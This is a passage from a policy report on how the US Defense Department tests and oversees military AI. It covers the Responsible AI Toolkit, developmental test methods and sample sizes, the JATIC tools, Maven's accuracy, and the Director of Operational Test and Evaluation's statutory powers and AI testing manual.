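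### The generative AI toolkit and later changes

In December 2024, the CDAO released a second toolkit, this one for people leading projects on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It was meant to put into practice an earlier memo on the technology's risks. The CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) says the new toolkit keeps much of the original's structure and content but adds or changes some questions and lists 33 more tools.

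The new toolkit also has a guide that helps a team decide, before a project starts, whether generative AI is the right technology. For instance, a unit that wants to find passages in repair manuals might learn that an ordinary search engine would do the job without inventing instructions.

The CDAO promised regular updates and planned to merge the new material into the original website. Its *Responsible AI* page still linked to both toolkits in September 2026, so the generative AI version was still available after the reorganization. It is less clear whether anyone was still maintaining it. The February 2026 page for the original toolkit used the new name "Department of War", but the CDAO still called the toolkit a "minimum viable product", meaning an early version, as it had in 2023.

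The original did change in other ways. In the first version, the ideation stage included instructions to consider privacy, human and civil rights, and bias, along with a suggested procedure for ethical tradeoffs. The CDAO later removed both from that stage and renamed the step "Design to Reduce Ethical/Risk Burdens" to "Design to Reduce Risk". It added questions about data sensitivity and about the team's discussions with the official who authorizes software to run on DoD networks. It kept the questions about error rates, misuse and human approval. A team buying the vehicle detector would still find the problem with towns but might spend less time considering the people who live there.

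Descriptions of the toolkit also changed. In early 2024, the website had a "GATE" filter that showed only the most essential questions. By September 2025, *Operationalizing AI Assurance*, a set of slides by the division's chief (Johnson, 2025), called the same feature the "Rapid Deployment Toolkit". The slides also described the toolkit as a way to document an assurance case and promoted a portal where teams could share tools and documents for reuse.

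Teams on classified networks have had less help. In February 2026, the CDAO offered the toolkit only at Impact Levels 2 and 5, two DoD cloud security levels that do not cover classified information. *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024) had listed versions for classified ("high-side") networks as planned, but Brooks's list six months later omitted them. This fits the Marine Corps respondent's 2025 statement to GAO that the classified environment lacked responsible AI tools.

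A classified project can copy the public questions into a document and answer them there. But its staff would lose the website's filters and would have to get each piece of recommended software approved for their network. Classified projects probably include some of the department's most dangerous uses of AI, where a thorough assessment matters most.

### Why a manager would use it, and what a bad answer does

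The toolkit has no legal or policy authority, so program managers don't have to use it. The CDAO's main argument for using it is that they will need much of the same evidence for other reviews anyway. Before DoD software runs on a network, an official normally has to grant it an authority to operate, and some projects also need a legal review. Developers of autonomous weapons have to show that they have plans for following the ethical principles. A completed assessment can supply material for all of these reviews, and the manager can also present it if the project later comes under scrutiny.

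Other DoD offices can add some pressure to use the toolkit. The DoD CIO's *AI Cybersecurity RM Tailoring Guide* tells its users to consult the toolkit alongside it. A contract can go further and require a company to complete an assessment. Some companies' agreements with the Defense Innovation Unit did so in effect, because the unit had to accept their worksheets.

A bad answer has no automatic consequence. If the team admits that its data does not represent towns, it should write a statement of concern. If the question is a gate, the CDAO recommends resolving the concern before going on, but the manager can still proceed without doing so. The toolkit's accompanying risk guide is no stricter, as the CDAO states that the guide's questions are neither "go/no-go criteria" nor an authority to operate.

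Someone with the authority to act on the answer therefore has to read it. An official who sees the result for towns can withhold approval or limit the detector to open country. This gives the manager a reason to be vague, because an honest record of an unsolved problem may delay the project. But a written warning also makes it hard for anyone to claim later that they did not know about the problem.

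It is also hard to find out how many projects have used the toolkit. The CDAO explains that a team can complete the assessment without an account and save the answers on its own computer. The office therefore has no automatic count of users. In 2024, Johnson and Hanna said they wanted to track how responsible AI affected mission success, and a dashboard for following progress across programs was in development. The CDAO does not appear to have published results from either.

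### Paperwork or faster adoption

CDAO officials have consistently presented the toolkit as a way to speed up adoption by building trust, as Radha Plumb did when CDAO released the generative AI version. With the vehicle detector, for example, asking about towns before signing the contract might take the office an afternoon and some extra footage. If the office instead finds the problem during a trial with crews, it may have to retrain the model, repeat the tests and tell a commander that the system will be months late.

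The opposing worry is that people will fill in the forms to satisfy a reviewer and then build the system they would have built anyway. The Defense Innovation Unit's experience gives this some support. The first answers were short, and the unit reported that a successful process meant people had identified and documented the issues, not necessarily that anyone had resolved them. A team can also write an excellent monitoring plan and never carry it out. DoD customers rarely set aside money to monitor models after deployment, and many lacked the people or tools to do it, so they relied on companies to monitor themselves.

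The workload makes this more likely, because the full toolkit has more than a hundred questions and instructions. Its designers knew that assessments can overwhelm a small team, so they included filters and a short version containing only the gates. But the CDAO also tells small teams to work thoroughly through every step. A team of two with a deadline will probably use the short version or write one-line answers.

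The one piece of evidence linking responsible AI to better work comes from the Defense Innovation Unit, which noticed that companies with a solid grasp of responsible AI also tended to perform better overall. It concluded that a company's plan for responsible AI could help buyers judge its technical competence. But the unit published no figures, there were only 11 companies, and good engineers would probably do well at both responsible AI and the rest of the work. The pattern is a reason to ask bidders these questions, although it does not show that answering them improves a product.

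The pilot also had help that most toolkit users lack. On each project, a program manager and a technical expert worked with a dedicated responsible AI team, which included ethics specialists and could reject a one-line answer and ask for a better one. The CDAO's toolkit is for self-evaluation, and the short-staffed division behind it could hardly check every project's answers. The criticism that the process is just paperwork is therefore more convincing against the toolkit as most teams are likely to use it than against the original worksheets.

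The unit recommended including the responsible AI work in the contract's statement of work from the start, with its own schedule, budget and division of responsibilities. The company can then charge for the time it takes to answer properly, and the program office can reject inadequate answers.

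## Technical testing of AI models before operational trials

A project team that works through the toolkit may record that its vehicle detector could miss trucks in towns. Before an ordinary crew tries the software on a realistic mission, developmental testers measure how many trucks it misses and look for the conditions that cause the misses.

### Who the testers are

The CDAO's assurance staff write test methods, build software for other testers and help individual programs with their tests. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a staff briefing to recruit partners, defines their mission as giving people "justified confidence" in DoD's AI. Jane Pinelis, then chief of AI assurance, had used the same phrase in CDAO's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022). The staff wrote mainly for working testers with no background in machine learning and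 hoped to get them 80 to 90 percent of the way to a sound test. The rest still takes a specialist, and the first problem on the staff's list was that DoD's AI testers lacked maturity and knowledge.

A second group works in the office of the Director of Developmental Test, Evaluation, and Assessments, which reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. In February 2025 this office published the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which also summarizes the CDAO's methods. That September, the Department of Defense's companion *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covered machines that act physically without continuous human control. By then the CDAO had been moved to report to the same under secretary, Emil Michael. He therefore oversees both groups that write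 DoD's methods for testing AI during development, and he is also responsible for getting AI into service quickly.

Test teams in the military services plan and run the tests. In 2023 it was unclear who was in charge of AI testing in the Air Force. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) urged the Secretary of the Air Force to name a senior "champion" for it, either a general or a civilian of equal rank, with long experience in both AI and testing and the power to make changes on behalf of the Secretary and the service chiefs. The champion would settle who reports to whom among the organizations involved, which ranged from the department's data and AI office to flying, space and cyber units. Without that power, an expert could recommend a standard test and every unit could keep using its own. More than a year after the report,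 the Air Force was still building its AI governance system.

### Testing the model alone

In May 2024, the CDAO published four frameworks for planning tests. They cover the model, its integration into a larger system, the people who use it, and its performance in realistic operations (CDAO, 2024). The frameworks overlap, and a program may retest the model several times, but it usually tests the model first because faults are easiest to trace there.

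Testers of ordinary equipment assume that its behavior changes smoothly. An aircraft, for example, has a known range of speeds and altitudes, and engineers know from physics to expect problems near the speed of sound. Testers can therefore measure performance at a few well-chosen points and estimate the values in between, a method known as design of experiments. This assumption fails for machine learning. A tiny change in an image can reverse a model's answer, and failures may be scattered throughout the normal range of use, where no theory predicts them. The Department of Defense warns that design of experiments tends to make such systems look more predictable than they are and to miss their worst behavior.

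It advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately. Conventional test designs may be good enough for average performance. For the worst case, testers use adversarial search, in which the result of each trial determines the next. For example, software might take a clip in which the detector finds a truck and try darkening, blurring or slightly tilting it. It would keep whichever change most reduced the detector's confidence and repeat until the detector no longer found the truck. Automated search tools need an approved simulation to work in, so a program that has not paid for one cannot use them properly. For some models, mathematicians can also calculate a limit on the worst possible error.

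These tests depend on the data. Engineers divide their footage into training data for teaching the model, validation data for comparing versions, and test data that they set aside until the end. If clips from the same flight end up in both the training and test data, the detector will score well partly because it was trained on the same trucks. The CDAO staff told other testers that "you will almost certainly get it wrong the first time" and advised them to keep some data back for later. They had also learned to expect a program's original measures of success to be the wrong ones.

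Even if the training and test data are properly separated, tests on footage of desert roads alone will not show how a model performs when crews fly over towns. DoD therefore encourages developers to supply a "data card", which describes where the data came from and how they processed it, and a "model card", which states the model's intended uses and known weaknesses. A tester who sees only desert locations on the data card knows to check how the model performs over towns.

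### How many trials are enough

Suppose the contract requires the detector to find at least 90 percent of vehicles, and the tester wants 95 percent confidence that it does. Let p be the detector's chance of finding any one vehicle. If the trials are independent, its chance of finding all of n vehicles is pⁿ. A detector that falls short of the requirement has a p below 0.9, so its chance of a perfect score is below 0.9ⁿ. The tester needs enough vehicles to make that chance 5 percent or less:

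0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) ≈ 28.4

The tester therefore needs 29 vehicles and no misses. With 28, a detector just below the standard would still have a 5.2 percent chance of passing. The same calculation for a 99 percent requirement gives 299 vehicles.

If the tester allows one miss, the calculation must add the chance of exactly one miss to the chance of none. The condition becomes 0.9ⁿ + n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05, and the smallest n that satisfies it is 46.

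| Required detection rate | Misses allowed | Vehicles needed | Vehicles needed for four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 29 | 116 |
| 90% | One | 46 | 184 |
| 99% | None | 299 | 1,196 |

Here, "95 percent confidence" means that a detector below the standard would pass this test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the detector has a 95 percent chance of meeting the standard.

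Small tests also fail many good detectors. A detector that actually finds 95 percent of vehicles has only a 23 percent chance of finding all 29 in a 29-vehicle test, and a 32 percent chance of missing at most one in a 46-vehicle test. A manager who pays for the smallest possible test will therefore probably see a sound product fail. The tester may then be tempted to extend the test. If the tester plans for 29 vehicles but extends the test to 46 after one miss, a detector exactly at the 90 percent threshold has about a 7 percent chance of passing, because it gets two chances. The tester has to choose the plan before seeing any results.

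The calculation is also valid only if the trials are independent and representative. Twenty-nine clips of one truck, filmed on a single pass, amount to little more than one trial. If the clips show 29 different trucks, all on desert roads, the result supports a claim only about trucks on desert roads.

To make separate claims about desert and town, by day and by night, the tester needs a full set of vehicles for each of the four conditions. Running four tests also raises the risk that a poor detector will pass one by luck. A detector that finds just under 90 percent of vehicles in every condition would have about an 18 percent chance of passing at least one test. Reducing that risk to 5 percent takes 42 vehicles per condition, or 168 in all.

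When the contractor updates the model, the old test result strictly applies only to the old version. The tester can rerun the old clips to check whether anything has broken, but a good score is weak evidence if the engineers have used those clips to improve the detector. A fresh test after every monthly update would take 1,392 new vehicles a year for the 90 percent requirement and 14,352 for the 99 percent requirement. Few programs could test the larger number. They could run smaller tests after minor changes by assuming that most of the old evidence still holds, but that assumption is hard to defend for a model that reacts sharply to small changes.

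Testing an AI model on a representative sample measures its performance only under typical conditions. If an opponent discovers that one pattern of netting hides trucks from a detector that scored 90 percent on such a test, it will soon put that netting on every truck, and the score will no longer predict the detector's performance. Testers therefore also need to search for ways an opponent could make the model fail.

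### The JATIC tools

Most programs would struggle to write software for all this themselves. The CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) supplies it ready-made. Bennet (2022) reports in *DoD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation* that in November 2022 the office asked companies for prototypes to test models that detect objects and classify images. By 2024 the program listed 11 tools, five of them existing open-source products. Developers include IBM, Kitware and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

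The CDAO limited JATIC to testing models because the same tools would be useful for many missions, and because testers need to understand the model before they can test the system around it. Within that limit, it started with image models. These are some of the tools a team could use on the vehicle detector:

| Tool | What it does | What the tester might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Robustness Toolkit | Alters images in realistic ways, based on how sensors work | How much a shaking or badly focused camera reduces the detection rate |
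| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Simulates deliberate attacks and possible defenses | Whether a painted pattern can hide a truck |
| XAI Toolkit | Marks the parts of an image that most influenced the model | Whether the detector is responding to the truck or to the road under it |
| Dataset analysis metrics library | Measures how similar two sets of data are, and how data changes over time | How far the town footage differs from the training footage |
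| RealLabel | Uses the model's output to find probable labeling errors | Whether some "misses" are really mistakes by the people who labeled the clips |

The tools are libraries in Python, a common programming language, and share a standard way of representing models, data and measurements, so a tester can run the same detector through several of them without rewriting it. The program offered RAVEN to teams with no suitable computing setup. RAVEN is a package of open-source software that stores models, records experiments and runs test plans automatically. Another tool, Gradient, turns results into PowerPoint slides, and may help as much as any of the other tools in getting findings to decision makers.

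The CDAO's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* described JATIC's products as publicly available. Contractors can therefore use the same tools to find faults before the government does. But they may tune a model to the tests, so the government's testers still need footage those contractors have never seen. The results also depend on the tester's choices. Simulated haze can show that the detector is fragile, but passing that test does not prove that it works in real haze.

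### From the model to the crew

A model that works alone can fail once engineers install it in a larger system. A drone's data link may compress the video, a new camera may produce slightly different colors, or, in the Department of Defense's example, the lens may be dirty. The CDAO advises engineers to finish testing the model first, make sure the rest of the system is stable, and then add components one at a time, testing after each. If the detection rate drops after they connect the data link, they know where to start looking, whereas if they had connected everything at once, they might have to take the system apart to find the cause.

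Testers at this stage check whether the system does its job, how reliably it does so, whether it is secure, and whether its parts work together and exchange information correctly. To measure reliability, they have to record wrong answers as well as stoppages, and keep that history through each new version. The traditional measure, the average time between breakdowns, is not enough because software does not wear out, and a detector can run for a thousand hours without crashing while missing trucks the whole time.

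The next step is to test how the crew works with the system. The CDAO's framework lists 13 things to examine, including whether people can predict what the system will do, whether they know its limits, and how they cope when the workload suddenly rises. No ready-made measurements existed for two of them, the system's explanations of its own output and unexpected behavior that emerges in use. The framework also calls for testing the training on representative users, since engineers and handpicked "golden" crews would make the training look better than it is.

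Much of this depends on operators' trust in the system, which can be too high or too low. In 2003, Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry cite the case because the batteries' largely automatic mode had conditioned operators to trust the system's output without question. Test pilots in a DoD program on autonomous air combat trusted the software too little, often overriding it too early because its tactics were unfamiliar, according to *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by a fellow in an AI safety program.

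A tester could look for both mistakes by showing drone crews a mixture of true and false alerts from the desert and from towns. Suppose the detector is right 90 percent of the time in the desert and 60 percent in towns. A crew that trusts the detector appropriately would check the town alerts more carefully. If the crew accepts nearly all the alerts in both places, which the model's accuracy alone would not reveal, the project needs better training, a clearer display or a rule against using the detector over towns.

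Problems are cheaper to fix when developers hear from operators early. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends placing operators with developers near the start of a program. It also urges the offices that write responsible AI policy to work with engineers on measures that testers can use. For instance, testers can't check whether a system is "equitable" until the term is defined as something like a maximum difference in error rates between regions.

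### Watching a system after release

In 2022 the CDAO's assurance staff added testing after deployment to their work. CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) gave three reasons: developers would keep updating the software, conditions would drift away from the training data, and opponents would adapt to a system's weaknesses. The staff still had to work out what equipment to put on a system in service and what to do when its performance declined. The 2025 guidebook on AI leaves each program to set up its own process for deciding when to act on a deviation.

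Monitoring is harder than testing because nobody has labeled the live video. Analysts can mark each alert as true or false, and a rising share of false alerts would show that something had changed. But a truck that the detector misses produces no alert, so the records could appear to improve while the detector missed more trucks. To catch this, staff have to watch a random sample of the video that produced no alerts. The project has to budget analyst hours for this review, although the software was supposed to save those hours.

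### What the public knows about Maven's accuracy

According to Kane and Chaudhry, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time in evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. These figures date from 2024, and Kane and Chaudhry knew of no newer public ones as of August 2026.

A difference of 24 points would rarely arise by chance, even if each test included only 50 objects. The 60 percent figure is harder to interpret for someone using the system, because it could be the share of real objects that Maven found or the share of its labels that were right. A missed object can leave the analyst unaware of a target, while a wrong label wastes the analyst's time or, if nobody catches it, puts the wrong object on a target list. The average also does not show in which conditions Maven performed worst.

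Maven had improved by then. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its first deployments, from late 2017. Maven has probably improved further since. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports dramatic progress in the platform that displays Maven's detections but gives no new accuracy figure.

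The best evidence for Maven concerns productivity. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps used the platform to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. This is compatible with the 60 percent figure, because software that is often wrong can still save a lot of work if it searches quickly and people check what it finds. The checking is then the main safeguard, and it weakens as the pace rises. One officer said "Accept. Accept. Accept." when describing to Manson how he or she approved detections.

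Kane and Chaudhry argue that DoD has no independent way to measure whether the gap with human analysts has closed, and that nobody inside or outside the program can say how many of Maven's identifications were correct during the 2026 war with Iran. Outsiders can't verify the claim about insiders because much of the program is secret. But DoD could respond without revealing how Maven works by repeating the 2024 comparison with the current models and publishing the two percentages.

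In March 2026, Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered that oversight of the platform move within 30 days to the CDAO, which also writes the test methods. The CDAO's assurance staff may now find it easier to get data from the program, but they would be testing one of their own office's most important products.

### Why general-purpose models are harder to test

The sample-size calculation works because a clip either contains a vehicle or doesn't, and the tester can collect clips like those the crew will see. But a large language model, which generates text in response to written requests, might be used both to summarize reports and to compare plans of attack. Nobody can draw a representative sample of everything users might ask. Experts may also disagree about whether a summary is good, so the tester has to decide what counts as an error before measuring the error rate.

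The number of trials grows with the number of tasks. Testing twenty tasks in four conditions, at 29 trials each, requires 2,320 successful answers to support a claim of 90 percent reliability for each combination, and still leaves all other tasks untested. The Department of Defense acknowledged this limitation in its February 2025 guidebook, which describes generative AI testing as "still in its infancy". Testers may need to identify the tasks a model does unreliably, as well as measure how well it does the task in the contract.

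Language models can also pass on other systems' mistakes. In Maven, they can process thousands of detections from the image models and look for patterns over time. If many of those detections are wrong, the result may be a fluent account of a pattern that does not exist. A tester who checks the two models separately could miss this. To catch it, the tester would have to feed the language model realistic errors and check whether it flags them. By 2024, the CDAO staff had concluded that generative AI made it even more important to test the person and the software together.

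Frequent model releases add to the testing burden. In May 2026 DoD went from one authorized supplier of advanced models on its most highly classified networks to eight, and it has set itself a 30-day deadline for deploying new models. Kane and Chaudhry say that the department relies heavily on tests provided by the vendors. These tests may be honest, but vendors choose which results to show, and without DoD's classified data they cannot easily find out how their models perform on the missions that matter most.

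One remedy is a set of standard tests, or benchmarks, that DoD owns. The department began a pilot with Scale AI in February 2024. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes turning such efforts into a permanent program in the CDAO, with a central store of tests and results. Vendors would have to take the tests before winning a contract, and DoD would repeat them after deployment. The memo also proposes doubling a $10 million testing and research budget. Shared tests would let a buyer compare eight vendors on equal terms. They would become less useful once vendors learned to train for them, so DoD would have to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

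Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for independent testing at universities and federally funded research centers, partly outside DoD. The testers would compare target recognition with human analysts on classified data, repeat attacks on each new version of a language model, and measure how carefully operators check the model's output when working at wartime speed. Congress has already authorized a place to experiment with AI, a team drawn from several offices to evaluate it, and a subcommittee to assign responsibility for oversight. DoD had set up none of them by August 2026, though all three deadlines had passed.

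### What testers decide and what they advise

Developmental testers can choose the test clips, keep them from the contractor, and refuse to write that the detector works in towns if the evidence does not support it. The program manager controls the money and the schedule, and other officials decide whether to buy or field the system. The Department of Defense expects testers to describe the risks so that leaders can weigh them, but does not make testers accountable for the use of AI.

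The guidebooks do not change this balance. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems states that it "is not a directive" and does not cover organizational responsibilities. The CDAO's frameworks are also advisory. Its staff hoped some of the recommended practices would become policy, which would strengthen testers' position in negotiations with programs.

Until then, a tester's influence depends largely on getting involved early. If the draft requirement says that the detector must work "in all weather", the tester can point out that nobody could prove it, and suggest a detection rate in rain, snow and haze instead. Once the contract is signed, the contractor can charge for that change. CNAS also wants contracts to require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI, because testers may otherwise not know there is a model to test.

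Autonomous weapons are the main exception. A DoD directive requires a senior panel to check that testing plans are in place before formal development begins, so a program manager who has ignored the testers has to explain any missing plans to higher-ranking officials.

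## The operational test director's power over AI systems

A developmental tester who finds that the vehicle detector fails in towns can advise the program manager to fix it, but the manager can decline. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has more power. Under federal law, a major program cannot begin operational testing until the director approves the plan, and it cannot go to full-rate production until the director has reported on the results. DoD also uses "DOT&E" for the director's office.

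### Powers in the statute

The military services both buy weapons and test them, so an officer who reports that a weapon failed may be contradicting superiors who want it. Congress created the director's post in September 1983, and the director works outside the services. Section 139 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* sets out the terms of the job. The President appoints a civilian with the Senate's consent, and can remove the director but has to give Congress the reasons. The director and staff are independent of the under secretaries who develop and buy weapons. The director can also take a concern to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary without anyone else's approval. Deputy Secretary Feinberg put the CDAO under one of those under secretaries by memo, but he could not do the same to DOT&E unless Congress changed the law.

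Section 139 also entitles the director to see any DoD records that the director considers necessary and to send observers to any operational test. Without these rights, the office would depend on each program's own account of its test. In *Timely Provision of Test Data* (2010), a DOT&E memo, the director used these rights to ask other DoD organizations for prompt access to raw as well as processed data. For the vehicle detector, raw data would include the video and the record of every alert. The right to see records covers only those in the department, so if the contractor keeps the training data, DoD has to secure access through the contract.

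Section 4171 adds powers over individual programs, according to the U.S. Code:

- The director must approve the operational test plan and its funding in writing before a major program's test can start.
- The director decides how many units DoD buys for the test.
- The contractor's employees cannot help conduct the test, except in jobs that DoD plans to give them when the system is in combat.
- A computer simulation cannot by itself count as the initial operational test that a major weapon system needs.
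- After the test, the director reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat.
- The defense committees in Congress receive exactly the same report as the Secretary, who may attach comments.
- DoD cannot make a final decision to go beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches, until the committees have the report.

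The last rule requires a report, but not a favorable one. If the director concludes that the detector is ineffective, DoD can still order full-rate production once the committees have received the report. The director controls the sequence, because testing cannot begin without an approved plan, and full-rate production cannot begin until the test has been completed and reported.

DoD can also decide to use a system before the director has reported on it, but section 4171 then requires the director to report as soon as practicable after that decision. One drone crew could therefore be flying combat missions with the detector while another was still testing it.

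Section 4171 has no general waiver. The neighboring section of the U.S. Code requires live-fire tests of how well systems survive attack and how well munitions destroy their targets, but the Secretary can waive these tests by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The President can suspend that section in wartime.

An adverse report works mainly through the congressional committees that receive it, because they control funding and can ask the Secretary why DoD wants to buy something that failed. The pressure can be considerable, but it depends on whether members of Congress care about the program and whether they want it to succeed or fail.

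Congress amended section 139 in December 2025. PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, an unofficial copy of the current text, includes two changes that should help the office. The Secretary must request enough money for the director's duties, and the director can hire federally funded research centers to help plan tests and analyze data. A third change, whose effect is harder to judge, requires the director to make sure that operational testing supports the objectives of the defense acquisition system. A manager in a hurry could cite this duty to oppose a long test, but the director could answer that Congress left the office's independence in place.

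### The oversight list

The director applies these powers to programs on a list. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) puts every program that meets the legal definition of a major program on the list. The director can add a program if it may grow large enough to count as major, if Congress or DoD's leaders take a strong interest in it, or if it provides a critical combat capability or significantly changes an existing system.

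The statute gives the director the power to add programs, which is important for AI. The vehicle detector might cost a tiny fraction of what the drone carrying it does, far too little to make it a major program. If the director designates it anyway, its operational test needs the director's written approval, and a decision on full-rate production must wait for the director's report. The director could also use this power on AI that a service adds to equipment already in use, as the Air Force did with Maven.

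The instruction gives the director further powers over listed programs. The director approves the overall test strategy and the plan for each test, and changes during a test require the director's agreement. If the testers lose required data, the test remains incomplete unless the director waives the requirement. DoD could remove these powers without action by Congress.

The list had 173 programs in 2025, according to Legis1, a service that follows Congress. *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the director removed the GBU-57, a 30,000-pound bomb, after the Air Force dropped 14 of them on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and they worked as intended. Removing an AI model on the same grounds would be risky. Bombs of the same design behave much alike, but a detector that did well in one campaign may do badly in another country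 or after its next update.

Being on the list also guarantees little if the office's staff don't have time to read the program's plans. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to extend its oversight of programs on the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route. But GAO found in June 2026 that staff cuts since May 2025 had limited the "depth and breadth" of the office's oversight, including of those programs, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

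### What Manual 5000.101 requires

The rules for AI are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on December 9, 2024, the same day as the instruction. The instruction refers AI testers to DoD Manual 5000.97 instead, apparently by mistake.

**Coverage.** The manual applies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems regardless of how DoD buys them, including those in secret programs and missile defense. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, as the vehicle detector does. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) until test methods for them mature.

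Despite this exclusion, the director can still insist on an adequate plan under the general instruction if a listed system contains a language model. But the testers have no official procedure for the language model, which is the hardest part of the system to test.

**Data.** Besides the usual training, validation and test data, the manual requires an independent test set that the developer never sees. It must include both conditions like those in the training data and new ones, so for the detector it would contain both desert roads and towns. The program manager appoints a "trusted agent" who works with the operational testers to choose this data and hold it back. The manager must also give the testers access to the training data and the model's technical details, because otherwise they could not tell which conditions were new to the model.

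The **test strategy** document covers testing over the whole program, and each test then gets its own detailed plan. For an AI system, the strategy must include data and model cards, measures of performance, and plans for evaluating the system's safety, evaluating how people work with it, and monitoring it in service.

The manual names accuracy, precision and recall as examples of the measures to include. They can give very different impressions of the same detector. Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 clips contain a vehicle, and that the detector finds 90 of them and raises 495 false alerts:

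| Measure | What it means | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all clips the detector gets right | (90 + 9,405) / 10,000 | 95% |
| Precision | Share of alerts that are correct | 90 / (90 + 495) | 15% |
| Recall | Share of vehicles the detector finds | 90 / 100 | 90% |

A detector that never raised an alert would be 99 percent accurate on these clips. A strategy that measured only accuracy would therefore rate that useless detector above a useful one, so a reviewer should send the strategy back.

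The strategy must also show how the system follows DoD's five ethical principles, and the manual refers testers to the Responsible AI Toolkit for details. This gives the voluntary toolkit some indirect influence, since a manager who ignores it must still explain in the strategy how the system follows the principles. However, the manual sets no passing score, and it defines "equitable" only as fair and unbiased.

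**Risk.** The amount of testing depends on the risks. The team identifies the mission-critical functions, what could disrupt them, and what would happen if they failed. For the detector, disruptions could include haze, netting, a jammed data link, or training data corrupted by an opponent. The team repeats this assessment as the design and the threats change.

The manual has no formula for setting the number of trials from the level of risk, and the instruction requires only a "defensible" amount of testing. If a missed truck delays an analyst by a few minutes, a handful of flights and the earlier developmental results may be enough. If the same alerts help a crew choose targets, the team should test more kinds of terrain and include deliberate attempts to fool the model. Because deciding how much to test takes judgment, it matters that someone outside the program has to approve the decision.

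**Human-machine teaming.** Operational testers evaluate the crew and the software together. They examine whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and respond in time. They also check the training materials and the system's response time. The manual allows for physical measurements of operators, so testers could track an analyst's eyes to learn whether the analyst still looks at each alert late in a shift.

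The manual defines workload as how much work the system can handle, which leaves out how hard the system makes the crew work. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) does cover operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and notes that surveys are often the only way to evaluate them. But analysts cannot report trucks they never noticed, so testers need to compare the survey answers with what was on the ground.

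**Retraining.** The manual does not require a new operational test every time engineers retrain a model. The test plan must state how often they will retrain it, whether they will do so during the test, and what checks will follow. The program manager works with the testers to decide what will trigger further testing once the system is in service, such as the passage of time, a new sensor or a different mission. The testers also support measures that let a unit return to an earlier version if a new one does not work as intended.

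For a detector with monthly updates, a sensible plan might be to test each new version on footage the developer has never seen. The service would hold another trial with crews if detection fell by more than an agreed amount, or if crews began flying over towns. However, a manager could make the conditions for a new trial so loose that they would never be met. The director can reject such a strategy on a listed program, but on other programs it is up to the service to prevent this.

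In March 2026, DOT&E announced that it and its partners would "reexamine and overhaul" testing policy, guidance and manuals, so the manual may change or may already have changed. Test planners can find the current version on the website of DoD's Directives Division. The director can approve exceptions for listed systems, so some programs may follow different rules.

### From test strategy to report

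Suppose the Air Force wants a vehicle detector for a new drone that is on the oversight list. The service's operational test agency, the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, runs the trial. The Army's equivalent is the Army Test and Evaluation Command, and the Navy and Marine Corps have their own. A DOT&E staff member called an action officer follows the program.

The program manager sets up a test team at the start of the program. Its members include the agency's testers, developmental testers, future users, AI specialists and someone from DOT&E. The team writes the test strategy and helps shape the requirements and the contract. If nobody has asked for rights to the training data, the action officer can point this out at this stage, when it is cheapest to fix. In a review of how DoD tests weapons, GAO recommended revising policies to require testers' involvement in acquisition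 strategies. DoD fully accepted seven of the review's 13 recommendations, accepted five in part and rejected one.

The agency then writes the plan for the trial and sends the final version to DOT&E at least 30 days before the test. Suppose the plan calls for ten daytime flights over desert. The action officer compares it with the strategy, finds that crews will also fly at night and over towns, and advises the director not to approve the plan. The agency adds the missing flights and the program office finds the money. The action officer probably has the most influence at this stage, because everybody wants the test to begin and it can't begin until the director signs the plan.

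The agency next holds a readiness review, where it looks at the developmental results, known technical problems, safety certificates and the state of the equipment. If the detector misses most trucks in laboratory tests, the review is a chance to fix it before spending money on aircraft and crews.

Ordinary Air Force crews then fly the missions against realistic opposition, and DOT&E can send observers. If storms cancel two of the town flights, the agency cannot drop them on its own, because DOT&E has to agree to changes to an approved plan. If the DOT&E representatives on site can't be reached in time, the person running the test may go ahead with a changed flight but has to inform DOT&E as soon as possible.

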